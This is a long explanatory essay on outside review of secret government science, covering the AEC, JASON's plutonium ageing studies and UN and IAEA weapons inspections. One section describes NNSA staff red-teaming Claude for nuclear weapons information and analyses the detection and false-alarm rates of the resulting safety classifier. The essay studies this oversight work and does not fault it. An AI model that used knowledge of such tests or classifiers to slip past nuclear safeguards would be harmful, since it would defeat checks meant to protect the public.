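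The AEC needed a frightening figure to justify government insurance, but it feared that the coal industry and other opponents would use the same figure against nuclear power. It showed drafts to an industry committee, whose chairman advised it to send Congress a brief statement instead. Commissioner John Palfrey objected that the AEC was telling cities the risk was small enough for them to accept while telling Congress it was too large for manufacturers to bear.

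The commissioners chose a two-page letter, which said the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 report. Walker writes that they then hid the study. Commissioner James Ramey persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention it. When an activist asked for a copy, Palfrey, who had by then gone along with his colleagues, replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Congress renewed the insurance for ten years.

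The AEC left the report unfinished and told the activist that it did not exist, neither of which required secrecy powers. Walker thinks the decision did not deprive engineers of any vital new insight, but he concludes that "the agency's commitment to nuclear development compromised the integrity of its regulatory program."

The AEC released the papers in 1973 after a freedom-of-information request, according to the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International. The group presents 45,000 deaths as the study's finding, although Brookhaven had left casualty figures out of its drafts because they were so uncertain. If the AEC had published the study in 1965, it could have explained the assumptions itself. Instead it responded to WASH-740 with another study, which concentrated on how likely accidents were. The AEC's successor published the results in 1975, but in 1979 withdrew its endorsement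 of the summary after outside reviewers found that it understated the uncertainty.

### Gofman and Tamplin's radiation estimates

In 1963 the AEC set up a programme at Livermore to study the effects of fallout on health, and recruited John Gofman, a physician and chemist, to run it. The biophysicist Arthur Tamplin led a group there. In 1969 Gofman and Tamplin turned from fallout to nuclear power.

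Federal guidelines at the time allowed the general population an average radiation dose of 0.17 rads a year from nuclear energy. In *Low dose radiation and cancer*, Gofman and Tamplin (1970) calculated that if every American received that dose, at least 16,000 more people would develop cancer or leukaemia each year. They had little data on small doses, so they extrapolated from large ones, assuming that harm was proportional to dose and no dose was completely safe. They proposed cutting the limit to a tenth of that level.

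AEC scientists had two serious objections. A small dose spread over many years might do proportionally less damage, and the whole country could not receive a dose that the rules allowed only at the boundary of a nuclear plant. Gofman and Tamplin acknowledged that people were receiving far less than that dose. Many radiation experts outside the AEC also thought Gofman and Tamplin's assumptions were wrong.

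The AEC's treatment of them is harder to defend. In late 1969 a Livermore manager, Roger Batzel, made Tamplin revise a paper for a scientific meeting. Batzel objected especially to its call to stop building nuclear plants. Tamplin later said the edits left little but prepositions and conjunctions. Walker calls this an exaggeration, since the paper Tamplin delivered was still forceful. In 1970 Tamplin lost 11 of his 12 staff. The AEC blamed budget cuts, which did affect the whole laboratory, but Tamplin's group suffered so disproportionately that Walker concludes the loss was a reprisal.

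Gofman made it easier for the AEC to portray him as unreasonable by saying that there was not "a shred of honesty" in any of its officials and by accusing critics of fraud. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, thought that firing the two men would backfire and wanted the AEC to answer them in public.

While the AEC publicly dismissed Gofman and Tamplin, its own regulatory staff were privately proposing limits even stricter than the two men wanted. The public had no way of knowing this. The commissioners approved lower limits as design targets, but the Joint Committee blocked them. In March 1970 the AEC proposed a milder rule that plants should keep releases "as low as practicable".

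The estimates got a better test when the government asked the National Academy of Sciences, an outside body, to review the evidence. In 1972 the Academy's committee estimated that if everyone received the permitted dose, the radiation would most likely cause about 6,000 cancer deaths a year, within a range of 3,000 to 15,000. The committee called the existing limit unnecessarily high. Gofman and Tamplin had probably overestimated the danger, but they were right that the limit should be lowered.

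### The hearings on emergency core cooling

A reactor continues to produce heat after it shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. Until the mid-1960s the AEC relied on the containment building to keep the radioactive material in. Experts then realised that molten fuel in the new, larger reactors might break through the building. Safety came to depend on the emergency core cooling system, which sprays or floods the core with water.

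In late 1970, researchers at the AEC's Idaho test site heated a small model core with electricity, let the cooling water out through a break and turned on the emergency supply. Steam pressure kept the new water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the break. The test cast doubt on the calculations that engineers used to predict how emergency cooling systems would perform, but the model was too crude to show that real systems would fail. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and it had one cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four.

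The AEC had few other results to rely on. Milton Shaw's division both developed reactors and controlled the money for safety research. Shaw, the commissioners and the Joint Committee gave priority to the breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses. Annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from over $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The most important experiment, a deliberate loss of cooling water in a working test reactor, fell years behind schedule, partly because the contractor managed it badly. When Stephen Hanauer, who led the AEC's review of the problem, asked about the Idaho tests, he learned that staff had dismantled the model and had no money to rebuild it.

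The AEC tried to keep the results to itself and at first did not tell even the Joint Committee. The *Washington Post* reported them on its front page in May 1971. Less than four weeks later, the AEC issued interim rules for the cooling systems, before Hanauer's group had finished its work. At the time, the agency had more than 50 plant applications under review and a congressional hearing on licensing due within days.

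The rules required each emergency cooling system to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit, so that the tubes would not become brittle and shatter. But researchers at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory had found that the metal could turn brittle after 35 minutes at 1,950 degrees. They privately told the AEC they doubted the rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, criticised the rules publicly. In December a licensing board said it didn't know enough about emergency cooling to license a plant at Indian Point, near New York.

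The AEC then held national hearings on the rules from January 1972 to July 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists represented a coalition of environmental groups and could cross-examine the AEC's witnesses. Under questioning, experts from the AEC's laboratories and regulatory staff disclosed doubts they had previously expressed only inside the agency. The final rules, issued at the end of 1973, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees and restricted how much of the metal could oxidise.

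This was a fairly modest change after 18 months of hearings. Walker notes that engineers eventually resolved the remaining questions about the cooling systems, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had said the systems were likely to fail, was probably too pessimistic. But it was right that the AEC was licensing reactors before it had the evidence, and cross-examination made public the disagreements that the AEC had kept inside its internal reviews.

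### The case for the AEC

In 1946 the main alternative to the AEC was a larger role for the military. An earlier bill, which the War Department supported, would have let serving officers run atomic energy. The AEC kept bomb production under civilians who answered to the president and Congress, so people who feared military control had good reason to prefer it.

Experts were also very scarce. Clifford Beck, who led the AEC's side of the 1964 accident study, had worked on enriching uranium for the Manhattan Project before he started a pioneering nuclear engineering programme at a university. An independent regulator in 1954 would have had to hire people like him from the AEC or its contractors. Keeping the experts in one agency also made it quicker to apply knowledge from weapons work to power stations. This argument for a single agency was much weaker by 1970, when universities were training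 nuclear engineers and the AEC's laboratories employed many people who could criticise its designs.

Some scientists still raised safety objections, even though the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Proposals for reactors near earthquake faults at Bodega Head and Malibu in California failed after the AEC's reviewers objected. Its regulatory staff resisted putting reactors in big cities. An outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates to 1953 and Congress made a statutory body in 1957, repeatedly asked for more research on melting fuel. But commissioners responsible for both safety and promotion had to settle disputes between the safety staff and the people promoting reactors, and the Joint Committee pressed them to license plants faster.

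### The 1974 split and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974 and separated the regulation of reactor safety from the promotion of nuclear power. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, took over reactor safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over weapons, research and promotion, so one agency still both promoted nuclear power and made nuclear weapons.

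The NRC got its own research office, so it no longer had to ask reactor developers for safety data. It has five commissioners, no more than three from the same party, and the law lets the president remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Much of the staff came from the AEC and kept old habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

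More recent critics have mostly complained that the NRC is too slow and cautious. In 2024 Congress, with support from both parties, told it to license reactors more efficiently. President Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300, which he signed on 23 May 2025, the same day as his order on gold standard science. The order required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application, and reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum that the law allows.

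Gofman and Tamplin had assumed that no dose of radiation is completely safe, and the order asked the NRC to reconsider that assumption. Scientists disagree about it, and a review could be useful. But the order had already declared that models based on it lack a sound scientific basis, which makes it harder for the reviewers to conclude otherwise.

Another provision partly reverses the split. If the Department of Energy or the Pentagon has tested a reactor design and found it safe, the NRC must offer a faster route to approval and must not revisit risks those departments have already addressed. This avoids duplicated work, but it lets a department that promotes nuclear power settle some safety questions for the regulator.

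On 13 June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the president had not given the cause that the law requires. Three weeks earlier the Supreme Court had allowed Trump to remove members of two other agencies with similar protection while their lawsuits continued, so Hanson's legal protection was of little immediate use. The dismissal isn't known to have followed a dispute over a particular reactor. But the remaining commissioners had to judge applications knowing that the president wanted faster approvals and had removed one of their colleagues.

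Executive Order 14300 also affected what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did during a lapse in government funding. The web page for the commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) carried a notice that normal operations had stopped, but that critical health and safety work would continue, as would "essential progress" on activities specified in the order.

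## The nuclear weapons laboratories: outside review of secret science

The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of warheads, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts. They belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission until Congress abolished it, and since 2000 they have answered to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy. Much of their research can never appear in a journal. Until the United States stopped nuclear explosive testing in 1992, their scientists could settle an argument by exploding a warhead underground in Nevada. Since then the laboratories have depended on calculations, smaller experiments and criticism from other people with security clearances.

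### The annual assessment

President Clinton introduced a yearly assessment of the stockpile in 1995, and Congress made it law in 2002. Each laboratory director writes a classified letter on the safety, reliability and performance of the warheads their laboratory is responsible for. The director must also state whether the country needs an explosive test to resolve any problem. The head of US Strategic Command, the military command in charge of nuclear forces, writes a separate assessment. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense may attach comments but must send the letters unchanged to the president, who forwards them to Congress. A similar rule would probably have prevented the AEC from sending Congress two pages in place of its reactor accident study.

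The directors must also appoint red teams of experts to look for faults in the assessment, and summarise the teams' findings in the letter. A director who disagrees with the red team must therefore still tell the president what it found. Directors must report any serious problem discovered during the year to NNSA without waiting for the next letter.

Each design laboratory's toughest critics are probably at the other one. The AEC opened Livermore in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos competition. Each laboratory now analyses the other's warheads, using the other's data but its own computer codes. Physicists who have competed for their whole careers are unlikely to let each other's mistakes pass. But both laboratories rely on measurements from the same past nuclear tests, and the same agency funds them. Rivalry wouldn't help much if both made the same wrong assumption, or if both wanted Congress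 to fund the same programme.

The main calculation estimates whether the first stage of a hydrogen bomb, the primary, will release enough energy to set off the second stage, which supplies most of a large bomb's power. In the primary, ordinary explosives compress a plutonium core, called the pit, and start a nuclear chain reaction. Scientists estimate the margin, M, by which the primary's energy should exceed the minimum needed, and the total uncertainty, U, in their estimate. Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, explain that a warhead passes its yearly assessment only if M is larger than U.

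Plutonium is radioactive and slowly damages itself, so M may shrink as a pit ages. If M falls by a known amount S each year and U stays the same, the pit's lifetime in years is

T = (M − U) / S

where M and U are the values for a new pit. With made-up numbers, a warhead with a margin of 10, an uncertainty of 4 and a yearly loss of 0.05 lasts 120 years. With a margin of 5, it lasts 20. If a second group of scientists then puts the uncertainty at 4.5 instead of 4, the 20 years become 10. For a warhead with little margin, a modest disagreement about the size of the errors can halve its life, and in practice S is uncertain too. A laboratory has some freedom in making such judgements, which is a good reason to have outsiders look at them.

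### JASON

Many of those outsiders have come from JASON, a group of 30 to 40 scientists who advise the government on technical questions. About 20 physicists founded the group in 1960. Most members are university professors, and all have top-secret clearances. They meet for six weeks every summer in La Jolla, California (Finkbeiner 2011, *JASON past, present, and future*).

JASON's own leaders choose new members, who can stay until they choose to leave or the leaders ask them to. Government agencies bring questions and pay for each study. The group accepts only questions that are specific enough to have a technical answer, and it doesn't recommend policies. MITRE, a non-profit company that works for the government, manages the contract. Members earned $850 a day in 2004, which Finkbeiner thought was about a tenth of what they could have made as consultants to industry.

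JASON's members believe that secret research tends to go wrong because small, isolated groups of government scientists do it and nobody can send it out for ordinary peer review. JASON's sponsors told Finkbeiner that its members were often arrogant and naive, but also clever and objective. The Pentagon once ended a programme to build an electric gun for the army after JASON found that nobody could make the gun small enough for a tank. An agency's own advisory board might have suggested more research instead, to avoid giving offence.

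In 2002 JASON gave up its funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, rather than let the agency choose its members. DARPA, which supplied nearly half of JASON's budget, had told it to admit three particular people, and JASON replied that they did not meet its standards. Finkbeiner concludes that a government should want an adviser "independent enough to divorce you". But JASON could do without DARPA's money only because a more senior Pentagon office took over the contract.

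JASON has less control over what the public learns. Finkbeiner reported that half to three-quarters of its studies were classified. Where possible, JASON writes an unclassified summary of a secret study, but the agency that paid for the study decides whether to release the summary. Agencies can also withhold unclassified reports. In 2019 the Department of Agriculture refused to release one about measuring crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations (Aftergood, 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*).

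An agency that fears the answer can also avoid asking JASON the question. Congress sometimes prevents this by ordering a review, as it did for plutonium.

### The 2006 review of plutonium ageing

Rocky Flats in Colorado, the factory that made most American pits, closed in 1989. If the existing pits were going to fail within a few decades, the country would soon need an expensive new factory. Los Alamos and Livermore were studying the problem, but new pits would bring them work. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, says it prompted the amendment that led NNSA to hire JASON by asking Senator Jeff Bingaman to require an independent review by people with security clearances.

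NNSA asked whether the laboratories had found a "scientifically valid and defensible" lifetime for each type of pit. It also asked whether they were measuring the right properties of plutonium and whether their artificially aged samples resembled plutonium that had aged naturally. Thirteen JASON members, including the physicists Freeman Dyson and Sidney Drell, heard briefings from the laboratories between 2004 and 2006. They had several kinds of evidence to examine:

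- Records of past underground explosions that had used pits of different ages. Scientists had measured some of the important quantities to within 1–3%.
- Laboratory measurements of old plutonium, and of samples mixed with plutonium-238. This form decays much faster than the plutonium in weapons, so the samples suffered decades of damage in a few years.
- Computer simulations of how a primary would perform as the properties of its plutonium changed.

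The best-understood effect was the loss of plutonium through radioactive decay. Hemley and colleagues calculated that, if this were the only effect, pits would last from several hundred to more than a thousand years. The damage that decay does to the metal was harder to predict. Some scientists had feared void swelling, in which radiation creates tiny cavities that make the metal expand, but nobody had found any in aged weapons plutonium. Much of the damage also disappears as the metal's atoms settle back into place.

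The laboratories concluded that most types of pit would last at least 85 years. JASON put the minimum for most types above 100 years and said the laboratories were already planning or making changes to deal with the rest. Both figures are minimums, so they don't contradict each other. NNSA published both conclusions in *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006), and the agency's head said that factors other than pit lifetime now controlled how long the weapons would last.

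Hemley and colleagues acknowledged gaps in the evidence. For example, scientists had measured the strength of old plutonium by stretching it slowly under ordinary conditions, and nobody knew how well those results applied to the violent compression inside a bomb. JASON wanted more high-speed experiments, and samples with the equivalent of more than a century of ageing so that scientists could interpolate rather than extrapolate. Readers of the public version still can't tell which warheads fell below 100 years, or by how much.

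The review weakened the case for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that the Bush administration wanted. In 2007 the American Physical Society noted in background material that the JASON report had cast doubt on the need for the new warhead, and Finkbeiner credits one of the group's studies with helping to end the programme. A later JASON study found that refurbishing existing warheads could extend their lives for decades. The Federation of American Scientists, which opposed replacing them, believed that JASON had prevented a wasteful programme.

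### The Pentagon drops JASON

In late March 2019, days before JASON's five-year contract ran out, the Pentagon cancelled its plans for a new one. This also threatened the group's work for other agencies because, as an official explained to Aftergood, the Pentagon's contract was a framework to which any agency could add a study. The Pentagon was now offering to pay for only a single study, without that framework. The public found out on 9 April, when Representative Jim Cooper asked the head of NNSA about it at a hearing.

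According to the International Business Times, the Pentagon said it no longer needed JASON's advice. The official who talked to Aftergood did not know the real reason, and nobody has shown that the Pentagon was punishing JASON for a particular finding. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* points out that the office believed to be responsible had rescued JASON from DARPA in 2002.

NNSA had JASON studies in progress and temporarily took over as the group's sponsor. Defense News (2019) reported that NNSA's head told the hearing she had found JASON's reports thorough and its members knowledgeable. Congress then directed the Pentagon to keep using the group. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Pentagon requested no money for this in the following year's budget, so Congress authorised $3 million for the group's overheads.

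JASON kept its right to choose its own members, which protected it from political appointees but not from losing its funding. It survived because it had supporters in Congress and several customers, and a body that worked for one agency would have had neither. The AEC had to hold a hearing to remove Oppenheimer, but one Pentagon office could put all of JASON at risk by letting a contract lapse.

### Plutonium again, and a blacked-out summary

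In November 2019, a few months after NNSA rescued JASON, the group sent the agency a short letter about plutonium. JASON reported no impending problems with the stockpile but complained that, over the previous decade, the laboratories had given too little priority to studying how plutonium ages. It also urged the government to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible". The letter's detailed findings were in a secret appendix. NNSA (2020) told the Senate that it agreed with the letter and was working towards making at least 80 pits a year.

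The timing looks awkward because NNSA had just saved JASON, and the letter then gave it a useful quotation for its most expensive project. But JASON also criticised NNSA's laboratories in the letter, and its reason for urging haste was sensible. Rebuilding the factories and expertise would take so long that, even if everything went well, some pits would be 80 years old by the end. NNSA had adopted its production plan in 2018, before JASON wrote the letter, but Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, notes that the plan's justification rested partly on those two pages.

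Congress ordered a full study in 2024, which JASON completed in March 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the rush to make new pits, requested the unclassified summary under freedom of information law. In July NNSA sent it JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) with the entire text blacked out. The agency marked the pages with an exemption meant for internal government deliberations, much as the Department of Agriculture had done with the report on crops. NNSA did not claim that the text was classified.

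On 7 August NNSA released the summary after all. JASON had found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes seen so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". It still recommended setting up pit production that "may be needed" if problems appeared later. It also warned that some statistical analyses of old data were risky, and said outside experts should review them rigorously before officials used them for important decisions.

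In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), one of the group's scientists claimed that the study found no risk to the existing stockpile from ageing. JASON was more careful, describing present performance and saying that reliable predictions needed further experiments, with new lifetime estimates due by 2030. The full report remained secret, but the summary weakened the argument that old plutonium made new pits urgent, and NNSA had no good reason to hide that summary.

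JASON could thus reach an inconvenient conclusion but could not publish it. The public read it only because Congress had ordered the study, an advocacy group knew what to request, and the blacked-out pages caused embarrassment.

### Turning nuclear secrets into a filter for AI

NNSA has also had to share its expertise with an AI company that could not see the classified information behind it. In April 2024, NNSA staff began testing whether Anthropic's Claude would give away dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that in October President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. NNSA could not give Anthropic a full list of dangerous answers to block, because the list would have served as a weapons manual.

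In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two sides had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. They had worked as follows:

1. For a year, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment.
2. They used what they learned to write a list of warning signs that distinguish talk about developing weapons from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a level of classification that let them share it with Anthropic.
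3. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
4. Using examples from NNSA, Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them. NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, and Anthropic made improvements and repeated the test.

The warning signs let Anthropic apply NNSA's judgement without learning all the information behind it. An expert can tell a company that a line of questioning is worrying without explaining which answer would complete a weapon design. Similarly, using artificial prompts meant that Anthropic did not have to show the government its customers' conversations.

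### Ten dangerous conversations in a million

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop reported that the tests used more than 300 prompts.

Those figures are enough to estimate how many prompts of each kind Anthropic used. The classifier raised no false alarms, so its only mistakes were worrying prompts that it missed. These made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the worrying ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) were worrying. That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts out of 300.

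Eighty prompts is a small sample for measuring a rare error. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80 (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only false-alarm rates above about 3.7%.

Suppose that people have a million conversations with Claude, and ten of them are truly dangerous. A classifier that detects 94.8% will catch nine or ten. The number of harmless conversations it flags depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

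| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are truly dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | All |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | About half |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | About 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | About 0.09% |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | About 0.03% |

Perfect detection would catch an average of 0.5 more dangerous conversations. Cutting the false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would mean reviewing 900 fewer innocent conversations. But showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

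The bottom of the table probably overstates the problem of false alarms. The harmless test prompts were probably about nuclear subjects, but most people ask Claude about things like recipes and computer code, which a nuclear classifier should rarely mistake for bomb-making. If only 1,000 of the million conversations touched on anything nuclear, and the classifier never flagged the others, even a 3.7% rate would produce 37 false alarms. About one flag in five would then be real, and one person could read all the flagged conversations in a day or two.

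The harm a false alarm does also depends on what the flag leads to. When the Middle East was heavily in the news, Anthropic's classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. A company can tolerate many false alarms if a flag only leads to a second look, but far fewer if it blocks an engineering student's homework or gets someone reported to the authorities.

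### What outsiders could check

An outsider could do the arithmetic above but not much more. The warning signs, the test prompts and the NNSA-approved labels were secret. Anthropic's announcement did not give the false-alarm rate for real conversations or the share of them that the classifier monitored. Anthropic's best evidence from real use was that the classifier had flagged some of the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That was a fair blind test, but Anthropic did not publish how many of the testers' attempts the classifier missed.

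NNSA's involvement makes the results more credible, since its staff know far more about nuclear weapons than Anthropic's do. But NNSA both wrote the warning signs and approved the labels on the test prompts, so a danger that its experts overlooked could be missing from both. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, experts carefully review material on these threats before the forum releases it. Rival companies may therefore learn much more about the classifier than independent scientists do.

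Most of the missing statistics would not help anyone build a bomb, so Anthropic could publish how many harmless prompts it tested, how many real conversations the classifier flagged, and how many of those turned out to be innocent. But a reviewer with a security clearance would have to examine the warning signs. JASON would be an obvious candidate because its members already have clearances and review NNSA's work, though it would need to recruit or borrow people who understand AI models.

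### The partnership after February 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Fortune reported that the company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. NNSA told the Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it more often gives to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Anthropic challenged the label and lost in September (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

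Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced whether the nuclear work continued. The classifier runs on Anthropic's own systems, so the president's order did not require the company to switch it off. But NNSA's experts can't easily look for dangerous answers in a model they are forbidden to use. If the testing stopped, Anthropic would be using warning signs that NNSA drew from tests in 2024 and 2025 to screen conversations with much more capable models. When the Pentagon dropped JASON, Congress and other agencies stepped in. The classifier partnership was voluntary, and the quarrel that put it in doubt had nothing to do with how well the classifier worked.

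## International weapons inspectors and intelligence agencies

International weapons inspectors check whether countries are keeping their promises not to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government that breaks its promise will hide the evidence, so inspectors often need intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. JASON's reviews of plutonium mainly had to persuade Americans, but inspectors have to convince countries that distrust one another. If they take secret help from the United States, they still need Russia and China to believe them.

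### UNSCOM and American eavesdropping in Iraq

The UN Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and continued to pay them. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, despite heavy obstruction. Iraqi troops fired warning shots at unarmed inspectors, and officials spied on UN staff and moved material out of sites before inspectors arrived, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq Weapons Inspections, 1991-1998*.

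Intelligence agencies helped UNSCOM. The United States flew a U-2 spy plane over Iraq for it, and other governments passed on what they knew about Iraqi purchases abroad. In 1995 UNSCOM pressed Iraq to explain why it had imported tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, and Iraq admitted that it had run a biological weapons programme.

UNSCOM started listening to Iraqi communications in February 1996. According to a press report in the Global Policy Forum's archive, international inspectors eavesdropped from UNSCOM's headquarters in Baghdad, using scanners that the United States supplied. They wanted to find out how Iraq anticipated their visits and hid evidence in time.

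In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had also used the operation for its own purposes. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?*, confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, told the *Washington Post* he was convinced that the United States had used the eavesdropping to penetrate Saddam Hussein's security apparatus. The confidants accepted that it was partly meant to help the inspectors. Richard Butler, who ran UNSCOM, denied that his staff had spied or helped anyone else to spy.

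A more damaging story followed in March, when Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence services had placed agents and espionage equipment in UN inspection teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. UNSCOM had not authorised this, did not know about it and got nothing from it.

The inspectors had a good reason for their own eavesdropping, because they could not do their job while Iraq knew their plans. But they depended on American equipment and expertise, so they could not tell what else the United States was learning from the recordings. The hidden operation did not have the same justification. Vest and Madsen (1999) argued that the United States wanted information for future bombing, although they noted that press accounts disagreed about which agencies took part and how.

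These revelations damaged UNSCOM, though Vest and Madsen went a little too far in thinking they finally killed it. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it for four days, and Iraq was refusing to let them back. Security Council support for inspections had been weakening for years. But Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying for the Americans, mostly as an excuse to obstruct it, and the newspapers had now shown that it was partly true. Officials and diplomats said in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) that the inspection system was unlikely to survive the reports.

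### What UNMOVIC changed

A UN panel reviewed the inspections in early 1999. It recommended using UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments wherever possible, and using monitoring only to carry out Security Council resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). France, Russia and China abstained, according to the Washington Institute, so UNMOVIC started without the full support of the countries it most needed to convince.

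Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had previously run the International Atomic Energy Agency, became head of UNMOVIC. The UN employed his inspectors and paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue, so they did not owe their salaries to a government that might want a favour. Blix also insisted that intelligence flow only one way. Governments could give UNMOVIC tips through a single officer, but they would get nothing in return beyond what it reported to the Security Council.

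These rules made it harder to recruit experts and obtain intelligence. The people who know most about making chemical or biological weapons tend to work for governments, and some of them would not leave a national laboratory for a temporary UN job. Intelligence agencies also share less when they get nothing in return.

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003. Blix later told the BBC that his inspectors had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies had suggested, and weapons of mass destruction at none of them. After the invasion, American search teams with far more people and complete access found no stockpiles either. The intelligence was wrong, and the inspectors' failure to confirm it was good evidence of a problem with it.

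### How the IAEA tests what governments tell it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the namesake of proposals for an "IAEA for AI", handled the nuclear side of the Iraq inspections. Its ordinary work is closer to accounting. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and monitor it with cameras to make sure nobody diverts it to a bomb.

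This works badly for material that a country never declared, so the IAEA also accepts intelligence from governments. It tries to check that intelligence against evidence it can collect itself, such as commercial satellite images, trade records, interviews and visits. One of its best tools is a cotton swab, which inspectors wipe across surfaces so that laboratories can look for uranium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the form that bombs need, so a particle with a different proportion must have come from an industrial process. The IAEA sends samples to laboratories in several countries under code numbers, so the analysts don't know which country a sample came from.

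In early 2003 the IAEA applied this approach to two claims that the United States was using to argue for war. One was that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. VOA reported that the IAEA compared the format, contents and signatures of the documents behind this claim with letters from Niger's government, and discussed the charges with Iraq and Niger. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office years before its date. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

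Four days later, CIA analysts wrote in an internal memorandum, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), that they did not dispute the finding. They added that the United States had given the IAEA the documents the month before and had "expressed concern about their veracity". American officials had therefore doubted the documents in private, but the public learned of the problem from an international inspector.

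The other claim concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to import. President Bush had said in two major speeches that they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium (Warrick, 2003, *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*). Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. The IAEA looked at Iraqi design papers, purchase records and samples, and judged that Iraq would have had to redesign the tubes considerably to use them in centrifuges. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, ElBaradei reported no indication that Iraq had tried to import the tubes for centrifuges, and no plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

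Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy had also concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, but their dissent was in a classified assessment. The IAEA did not know more about centrifuges than they did, but ElBaradei could explain his conclusion in public, and nobody in Washington could order him to change it.

ElBaradei still couldn't make anyone act on his finding, and the invasion of Iraq began 13 days later. In December 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that American officials had listened to dozens of his phone calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for reasons to deny him a third term. He got the term anyway, because the IAEA's head is chosen by its 35-country Board of Governors, and a government that wants to remove him needs the support of many others.

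### The 2025 dispute over the Iran reports

The IAEA has investigated Iran's past nuclear work for more than two decades, partly with information from countries hostile to Iran. In September 2018, for example, Israel's prime minister publicly accused Iran of keeping nuclear material at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran. IAEA inspectors took swabs there the following year and found man-made uranium particles. They found more at two other sites Iran had not declared.

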